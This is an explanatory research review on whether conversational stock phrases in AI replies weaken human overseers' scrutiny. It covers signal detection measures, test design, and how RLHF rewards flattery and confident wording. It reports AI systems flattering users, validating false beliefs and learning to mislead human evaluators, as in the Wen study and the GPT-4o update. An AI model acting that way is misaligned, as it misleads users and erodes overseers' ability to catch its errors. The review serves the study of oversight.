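# Do stock phrases in AI explanations discourage people from questioning them?

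## What are conversational formulas, and how would we know that they suppress pushback?

Conversational formulas are conventional phrases that manage an exchange and add little or nothing to its content. Examples from chatbots and other assistants built on large language models include "Great question", "let me walk through this step by step" and "let me know if you'd like more detail". People who check the work of these systems usually see such phrases alongside it. Several fields study questions related to whether the phrases make people less likely to object when the work is wrong. Psychologists study how the ease of reading a text affects belief in it and how people treat automated advice, linguists study what makes disagreement awkward in conversation, and a growing number of researchers run experiments with language models directly. Few of those experiments vary the phrases while keeping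 the content the same, so much of the argument relies on inference from related findings.

An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's output and who can reject, correct or query it, such as a radiologist who reads an AI-drafted report before signing it or an analyst who reviews a model's summary of quarterly sales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into monitoring and intervening. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision. To intervene, the overseer must understand enough to see that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated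 advice or leave it unchecked even when other available information contradicts it.

Pushback is any act by which an overseer resists an output: asking for support, checking it, disagreeing, correcting it or refusing approval. Some of these acts leave no trace in the final decision, as when an overseer redoes a sum, finds it right and approves the report. Pushback is not good in itself, since objecting to a correct output takes time and may lead to a worse answer. Formulas suppress pushback if overseers resist the same output less when the phrases surround it, which is harmful when the output is wrong.

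### Six kinds of formula

Linguists call much of this wording metadiscourse, which *Metadiscourse* (Hyland, 2017) describes as the commentary that writers and speakers make on their own text. Hyland's inventory, drawn up for academic prose, includes "frame markers" such as "to conclude", boosters such as "it is clear that" and hedges such as "perhaps". Human writers use these devices often. In another paper with the same main title, Hyland counted one every 21 words in 240 dissertations by students in Hong Kong, though the count includes ordinary connectives like "but".

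Chat responses contain phrases that a dissertation doesn't need. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the habits of current models into categories that include stock framing (repeated openings, summaries and invitations to continue), routine praise and canned empathy. Six kinds of phrase matter most to the question of pushback.

| Kind | What the phrase does | Example |
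|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Announces what is coming or how to take it | "Let me walk through this step by step." |
| Booster | Raises the stated certainty of a claim | "Clearly, ..." |
| Ritual acknowledgment | Grants a doubt without answering it | "I see why you'd think that, but ..." |
| Praise | Approves of the question or of the person asking | "Great question." |
| Claim of candour | Presents the next words as frank | "Honest caveat: ..." |
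| Closing offer | Invites a further request | "Let me know if you'd like a chart." |

The claim of candour is the least studied of these, but readers have noticed it. The blog slhck.info (2026) lists "Honest caveat: X" among the recognisable habits of Anthropic's Claude models. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), a user study of people searching for datasets with language models, reports that the models' questions to participants were mainly offers of further help, and that participants seemed mostly to ignore them. A phrase that people ignore may still affect them, but this is a reason not to assume that every formula has an effect.

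Hedges, the counterpart of boosters, lower the stated certainty of a claim ("I'm not sure, but"). They have no row of their own because a hedge often carries information that an overseer needs. If a model hedges only its shaky claims, the overseer can use the hedges to decide which claims to check. Boosters could be useful in the same way if a model used them only where the evidence was strong. A rough test is to delete the phrase and see whether any claim about the world, or about how well the evidence supports it, is lost. The test won't settle every case. Hyland calls metadiscourse a fuzzy category and points out that the same word can be metadiscourse in one sentence and not in another. For example, "possible" comments on a claim in "it's possible that he was drunk" and describes the world in "it's possible to catch a bus here". Wu and colleagues add that a conventional phrase can orient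 a reader. A signpost that leads an overseer to the calculation might well produce more checking.

Conversational formulas are easy to confuse with sycophancy and with explanations. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation from a model that the facts do not warrant. Wu and colleagues point out that it cannot be measured by counting phrases, because one has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation called for. "Great question" before a correct and unwelcome answer is a formula but not sycophancy. As for explanations, a model may supply a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written after the answer and need not describe how the model reached it. It may also display its reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produced before the final answer. Both have content that an overseer can inspect. A placebic explanation is much closer to a formula, because it has the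 form of a reason but no information that supports the conclusion.

### The same error, bare and wrapped

Take an invented example. An analyst asks a model how sales changed, and the model replies:

> Unit sales rose from 40 to 50, a 20% increase.

The figure is wrong. Ten extra units on a base of 40 is an increase of 25%; the 20% comes from dividing by the new total instead of the old one. Now the same reply with all six kinds of formula:

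> Great question, and you're right to look at this. Let me walk through it step by step. Unit sales rose from 40 to 50, clearly a 20% increase. I see why you might expect a different figure, but this one holds up. Honest caveat: one comparison never tells the whole story. Let me know if you'd like a chart of this.

Both versions contain everything the analyst needs to catch the error with one division. The longer reply announces steps but contains none. Its only answer to the doubt it concedes is to repeat that the figure is right, and its caveat is unrelated to the mistake. Still, it might make an objection less likely in several ways. The text may read more smoothly and therefore feel truer (psychologists call the felt ease of taking in information processing fluency), or the analyst may mistake the announcement of steps for the steps themselves. An analyst who has just received a compliment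 may also feel slightly rude pointing out an arithmetic error. These are hypotheses, and a single reply cannot test any of them.

### Counting what overseers accept

A test needs many outputs, some right and some wrong, and a record of what overseers do with each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that overseers judge 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, once as bare text and once with formulas added. In practice, different people would see the two versions.

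| | Bare text | With formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 85 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | −0.89 |

A correct decision is either accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one, so bare text gives 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions and formulas give 76 + 9 = 85. Overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept, rises from 40% to 55%. Overall agreement with the model rises from 80 outputs to 87, but we could learn very little from that increase alone, because four of the seven extra acceptances are improvements and three are new mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the general point that agreement with an AI system cannot show whether people followed it when it was right or when it was wrong.

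The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In the model, each output gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs give a better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Discrimination is how well the overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones, which the model represents as the distance between the two groups. The decision criterion is the cut-off, which represents how ready the overseer is to accept any output at all.

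Count the acceptance of a right output as a hit and the acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.9 is about 1.28). Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With bare text, H is 72/80 = 0.90 and F is 8/20 = 0.40, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51. With formulas, H is 0.95 and F is 0.55, so d′ = 1.64 − 0.13, or about 1.52, and c = −½ (1.64 + 0.13), or about −0.89. A negative c means that overseers lean towards accepting. With formulas, these overseers distinguish right from wrong almost exactly as well as before, but they are more likely to accept both.

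*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, in which following correct advice is a hit. Other researchers count catching an error as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one uses.

The remedy depends on which of the two numbers changes. If d′ had fallen, the phrases would have made errors harder to see, and overseers would need better evidence or checking tools. A shift in c alone suggests that overseers can still spot errors as well as before but act on fewer of them.

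### Why trust ratings and overall accuracy can miss the effect

In the invented data, an evaluator who looked only at correct decisions would conclude that formulas help slightly. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so when overseers accept more outputs of both kinds, they accept many correct ones along with the errors. For overseers with this level of discrimination, the criterion that maximises correct decisions is about −0.90, almost exactly the one they use when explanations contain formulas.

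But that calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is, and it describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. If approving a wrong output is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is 0. By that standard, the overseers were already too lenient with bare text, and the formulas made them more so. Bare text leads to eight needless rejections and eight accepted errors, while formulas lead to four and eleven. The formulas therefore do net damage if an accepted error is more than one and a third times as bad as a needless rejection.

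Shifts like this occur in real data. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people working alone, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present (a shift in c of −0.19), and those who also got an explanation and uncertainty cues needed less still (−0.34). Knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination but had no effect on the criterion. A hit in this experiment meant detecting a theme, not accepting an output, and Benk and Miller changed the whole interface, so the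 result is not evidence about phrases specifically. It does show that people's standards of evidence can change without a change in measured accuracy.

However, Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions in tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, and found that people were too reluctant to take advice. When the AI system disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time; when it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Making such people more willing to accept advice would raise accuracy as long as the system is the better judge. This is a reason to report both kinds of error, and how much harm each does, before calling a shift in the criterion good or bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies skip this step and report only whether the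 human and the system together do better than the human alone.

Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of pushback. A rating reflects someone's attitude towards the system as a whole and doesn't separate the outputs that deserved trust from those that did not. High ratings can even accompany worse outcomes. Wu and colleagues describe three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, in which assistants that validated people's conduct left them less willing to repair a conflict, yet participants rated those assistants higher on trust. Conversely, an overseer might find "great question" irritating and give the system a low rating, but still approve its mistakes.

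### What a fair test holds fixed

To test whether conversational formulas suppress pushback, an experimenter needs to show each output with the formulas to some overseers and without them to others, keeping its correctness the same in both versions. The experimenter must know which outputs are correct, and some must be wrong. Comparing a chatty model with a terse one wouldn't isolate the effect of the formulas, because the two models will also differ in how often they are right and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

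Content must stay fixed as well. Asking a language model to rewrite a text "more conversationally" risks changing its claims; Wu and colleagues cite work in which even prompts restricted to grammar editing shifted the meaning of people's essays. Inserting set phrases into an otherwise unchanged output is safer. The phrases also need to be checked for content, since "Honest caveat: I have not checked the March figures" would give the overseer a real reason to look again.

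The wrapped reply about sales is also longer than the bare one, at 61 words compared with 10. If overseers accepted it more often, they might have been responding to its length, or have tired before they reached the arithmetic. A third version, padded to 61 words with material that neither helps nor hinders the check, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the formulas.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran an experiment close to this design, with language models in place of human overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or violated one of the customer's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but varied the accompanying account of the work, from none to eight steps, including a claim to have verified the requirement that a faulty recommendation violated. The models still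 caught almost every planted error, but they rejected more correct recommendations, with the rate rising from 39% to 60% where the evidence did not name the restaurant it concerned. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, although d′, which measures how well the models told correct recommendations from faulty ones, did not fall. More elaborate accounts were also longer, but rejections levelled off before the longest one, which suggests that length was not the whole cause. People may well react differently, and the models could always see the evidence against each faulty recommendation. Still, a study of formulas should allow for a shift towards either more or less pushback.

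Mixing all six kinds also leaves open which of them caused any effect. *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, shows how to test features separately. It starts with confident and cautious rewrites of the same paper, then adds or removes boosters and hedges separately, which reveals effects that comparing the two rewrites alone would not. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered the scores from all three models, as did adding boosters to the cautious version. Removing boosters from the confident version made a significant difference to only one model's scores.

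Finally, the test needs enough errors. A rise from 8 to 11 accepted errors out of 20 could easily be chance. To detect a true rise from 40% to 55% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect, an experimenter would need roughly 170 judgments of wrong outputs in each version, and more if the same people make many of them. If one output in five is wrong, that means about 850 judgments in total per version. Small samples of errors can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The standard correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing.

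## How often do models use these phrases, and why does training produce them?

Anyone planning such a test would first want to know which stock phrases models produce and how often. Nobody has published a good count for current models. Wu and colleagues looked for one when they revised their review of eight developers in October 2026, but found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The revision reports no original data. Forum posts and personal reviews make up 28 of the 64 entries in its bibliography, and they disagree. One user of xAI's Grok 4.7 complained of long preambles and recurring vocabulary, while a writer who compared two Anthropic models found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than Opus 5. We don't know how many unremarkable replies these people read before posting, so we can't calculate a rate from their reports.

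### Counting phrases in chat

Wu and colleagues do propose a way to get one. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern with only a weak connection to what the exchange needs, and they sort tics into seven categories. Besides stock framing, praise and canned empathy, these are favourite words (such as "delve"), rhetorical templates, local repetition and excessive elaboration. Signposts and closing offers both belong to stock framing, while boosters have no category of their own. For any pattern, the review defines two rates over N replies from the same model, in the same language and on the same kind of task:

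I = (replies that contain the pattern) / N

U = (replies in which at least one use of the pattern is unnecessary or inappropriate) / N

A program can measure I by matching text, but annotators must read the answers to measure U. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about spreadsheets, and 90 of the answers contain "let me walk through this step by step". In 30 of those, useful steps follow. In the other 60, no steps follow or the question needed none. Then I is 90/200, or 0.45, and U is 60/200, or 0.30.

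The number of phrases per thousand words depends on the length of replies as well as how many contain the phrase. A model that opens every 100-word reply with "Great question" scores 10, and one that opens every 500-word reply the same way scores 2, although users of both see the phrase in every reply.

Developers' own figures don't measure how often models use these phrases. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 includes an automated audit of sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 over roughly 4,000 investigations per model. These scores don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday conversations. A model could presumably do well on this audit and still end every reply with an offer of help.

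### What the essay studies found

Linguists have counted hedges and boosters more carefully, but in essays and articles. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) compared argumentative essays by ChatGPT with essays by British university students. The ChatGPT essays contained significantly fewer hedges, boosters and expressions of attitude, and relied more on transitions. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 articles of each kind and found hedges and boosters common in both. ChatGPT used more frame markers, which Pham interprets as reliance on a formulaic structure. Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT favoured references to other parts of the text ("as shown above"), whereas Pham found few. Even within academic prose, the counts seem to depend on the genre, and probably on the prompt and the version of the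 model.

A text with few boosters can still sound certain if it also has few hedges, so these results don't necessarily contradict the complaint that chatbots sound too sure of themselves. The bare reply about unit sales contains neither, and gives the analyst no hint that the percentage needs checking.

An essay also has no user to compliment and no user objection to acknowledge. When someone asks a chatbot for an essay, the stock phrases usually come in an opener before the text and an offer after it, so a study of the essay alone will miss them. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) used GPT-4o to strip comments such as "Certainly, here is ..." from model output before counting words. That made sense for a study of scientific vocabulary, but it removed the phrases this report is about.

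### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The usual explanation for these habits is preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large corpus, and usually fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. Raters then compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes this rating as low-paid, repetitive work that companies often outsource to the Global South.

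The raters' choices train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score, r. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the developer fits the scores so that they predict the choices through this formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice, and a reply that is one point ahead has a 73% chance. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write out the ideal result of this step. The trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to

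(original probability of the reply) × e^(βr)

where β is the strength of the push towards high scores. Accuracy enters the formula only through r, that is, only as far as the raters noticed and rewarded it. Wording that they liked enters in the same way.

Strong training can make a phrase common even when raters prefer it only very slightly. In an invented example, a model opens 20% of its replies with "Great question", and raters choose the reply with the opener 52.4% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. The opener therefore adds ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096 points of reward, and training multiplies the odds of its appearing by e^(0.096β), where β is the strength of training. The share of replies with the opener rises from 20% to 22% when β is 1, to 40% when β is 10, and to 82% when β is 30.

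The 52.4% comes from an experiment on different material, scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward asked people to choose between two versions of an abstract, matched for length, one of which contained many more of the words that a Llama model favours after post-training. They recruited participants from the Global South to resemble the people who make such comparisons for AI companies. In 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

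Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than replies that don't. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the original model shows the behaviour. A phrase that the original model almost never produces will therefore become only slightly more common unless its reward is very large, so part of the explanation must be the text and example replies that the model learned from earlier. Their experiments concern agreement with users' false beliefs. The reward was often higher for agreement than for correction, and this gap caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

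### What raters reward

Raters' preference for agreement is the best studied. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, including truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and raters also favored truthfulness.

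The effects on trained models were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

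In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later found that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this work might suggest. They scored replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on pairs of replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

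The gap grew to 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but it was slightly negative in Community Alignment. It evidently depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of inappropriate agreement other than human raters. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead of people, using grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without further training.

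Raters can also reward confident wording because they miss the errors in it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. Compared with the researchers' own careful annotations of a subset of the replies, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive replies than in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although the researchers could not tell which influenced the other. The prompts changed more than the boosters, since the cautious replies also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive was preliminary and rested largely on one model, Llama 2 13B Chat, which raters found more assertive than other models at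 the same level of quality.

Later work separates boosters from hedges and suggests that training mostly discourages hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference data and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small but significant difference. Raters showed no preference for boosters. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and boosted ones 0.82. Models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges, while the base models did the opposite. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a bias against hedges in newer reward models too. All of those tested scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

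The essays that Jiang and Hyland collected contain few hedges and few boosters. A reward that favours plain statements over both hedged and boosted ones could produce essays like these, although Jiang and Hyland did not study training. Losing hedges is worse for an overseer than losing boosters, because a well-placed hedge shows where to check.

### Approval without accuracy

If raters miss errors in convincing replies, a model trained on their approval might learn to give wrong answers that they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted far more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers about passages that evaluators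 approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the students spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. These figures measure overreliance directly.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies serious problems in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer Llama model, accuracy on the passages rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one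 of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators' mistakes are still a real finding about the original models, but a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. Wen and colleagues also did not test stock phrases. The misleading answers in their study relied on invented quotations, selective evidence and consistent arguments for the wrong conclusion.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user approval has gone wrong in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with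 other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's standard evaluations had missed the problem. The episode is only indirect evidence about stock phrases, because sycophancy covers much more than stock praise, but it shows that rewarding approval can change how a model treats hundreds of millions of people.

Training a model to sound friendly can also make its answers worse. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to sound warmer. An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for warmer replies, which required replies to reassure users and validate their feelings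 while preserving every fact. The warmer models still had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks. They were also about 40% more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

Some models that the researchers trained to be colder kept or improved their accuracy, so further training alone does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. A warm model can use a stock phrase where it should correct a false claim. For example, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, it might reply, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

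The warmth experiment fine-tuned models towards a chosen style rather than raters' preferences, so it cannot explain where the phrases come from. It matters for overseers because a warm manner may come with more errors. If warmth also makes people less willing to object, the two effects would compound.

### Tracing particular phrases to training

The clearest case of a reward producing a specific word is ChatGPT's use of "goblin". In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reports that mentions of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage that personality scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without them. During training, goblin mentions also rose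 by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many mentions of these creatures in the example replies used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 as well, and warns that training a model on its own output can reinforce a verbal tic.

Rewarding a friendly or helpful manner could spread "Great question" in the same way. This is an analogy, though, because OpenAI traced a noun used in playful metaphors, not a phrase used to manage a conversation.

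The evidence on signposts is somewhat more direct. Juzek and Ward had versions of the same Llama model from before and after post-training continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 uses per million words, and "secondly" from 6.1 to 103.4. Hyland classes words that number the parts of an argument as frame markers, so the result fits Pham's finding that ChatGPT uses many of them. However, post-training includes more than preference training, and the participants who compared abstracts were choosing between groups of words rather than individual ones. Their preferences may also change. The Reuters Institute reports that participants tended not to choose texts containing "nuanced", possibly because people now recognise it as typical of ChatGPT.

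The link between preference training and the other stock phrases is still conjecture. It is plausible for praise and ritual acknowledgments because raters mildly prefer validation, but the studies measured how far a reply agreed with the user, and a reply can agree without using a stock phrase. There is even less evidence that preference training produces claims of candour and closing offers, which might equally come from the example replies developers use for fine-tuning or from personality instructions in the system prompt.

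Two measurements would help decide between these explanations. The first is to give a model the same chat prompts and system prompt before and after preference training, and calculate I for each formula. The second is to ask raters to choose between replies that are identical except for the formula. If the formula becomes more common after preference training and raters prefer replies that contain it, that would directly support the preference-training explanation. Juzek and Ward's method already does much of this for single words, but anyone adapting it would have to keep the openers that Juzek and Ward deleted.

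## Why does easily read text seem truer?

Anyone who uses chatbots regularly has read their stock phrases many times, and familiar words are easy to read. Many experiments suggest that people find a statement more believable when it is easy to take in. If a familiar phrase also makes the claim beside it seem easier to take in, stock phrases could lead overseers to accept more errors without giving them any reason to.

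### From ease to belief

The usual explanation starts with something that speeds up reading, such as clear print or having read the same sentence before. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) calls fast or accurate processing objective fluency, and the conscious feeling of ease subjective fluency. The feeling is vague and at the edge of awareness, so readers notice that a sentence was easy but not why. When they judge whether the sentence is true, they count the ease in its favour. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, they do this because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them.

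People learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together, as Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. A coherent argument, for example, is easier to follow than a muddled one. Relying on ease is therefore often sensible, but it misleads people when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth.

### Repetition, colour and rhyme

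The earliest evidence came from repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino gave college students lists of 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, chosen so that few students would know whether they were true. The students rated how true each statement seemed on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time, and the rest were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed level. The rise occurred for both true and false statements. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber later showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

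However, repetition does more than make a statement easier to read. People may also remember the statement and assume that they learned it somewhere reliable. Bernstein (2005) notes that Hasher and colleagues did not frame their result in terms of fluency. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied the ease of reading without repeating anything. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often.

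Reber and Schwarz found a small difference, about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When they combined their results with earlier ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

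Rhyme is more relevant to stock phrases because it is a matter of wording. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 obscure rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and wrote two more versions of each by replacing a rhyming word with a synonym ("Woes unite enemies", "Misfortunes unite foes"). Sixty students each rated one version of every saying on a nine-point scale for how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the others 5.15 and 5.33, but when asked, every student denied that rhyming sayings are more accurate.

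It is less clear that ease caused the difference. The students found all three versions equally easy to understand. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh at first proposed that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, but a year later their *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) attributed the effect to processing fluency.

### How large is the repetition effect?

The best estimate of how much repetition makes statements seem truer comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026). Their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The statistic g is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements,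 divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a normal curve, a g of 0.37 means the average repeated statement is rated truer than about 64% of new ones.

Repetition raised belief in both true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), and the two increases did not differ significantly. In signal detection terms, repetition seems to change how readily people answer "true" (the criterion), not how well they tell true from false (discrimination). *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* partly supports this reading. It models response times by assuming that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer "true" or "false". People leaned towards "true" from the start when they had seen the question before. Whether they also gathered evidence for "true" faster depended on whether the analysis included the time spent reading the question.

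If formulas had as large an effect as repetition, they would improve the impression each output makes by 0.37 standard deviations. In the invented example of 100 outputs, overseers who read bare text accepted 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. The improvement would raise those figures to 95% and 55%, the same change the example attributed to formulas. An effect as small as that of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment would raise acceptance of wrong outputs only from 40% to 45%. This conversion is rough because it assumes that overseers' impressions vary as much as truth ratings do. Overseers can also often check an output, whereas people in these experiments usually had only the statement to go on.

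### When ease counts for less

The size of the repetition effect depends heavily on how people first encounter a statement. In the table, a negative value means people later believed the statement less than a new one.

| At the first reading, people ... | Effect of repetition, g |
|---|---|
| read passively | 0.47 |
| did a task unrelated to truth | 0.42 |
| judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
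| received no warning that some statements might be false | 0.44 |
| received such a warning | 0.34 |
| saw the claim qualified by words such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 |

When people judge whether a statement is true the first time they read it, the illusory-truth effect nearly disappears, and the remaining effect of 0.10 is not significantly different from zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same for advertising claims, whether people had seen a little advertising or a lot. This protection seems to wear off after about two days.

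This is encouraging for oversight, because overseers judge accuracy from the start. But those experiments measured how one judgment of truth affects a later one, and an overseer often makes only one judgment. Where colour and rhyme had an effect, they influenced people who were judging truth or accuracy on first reading.

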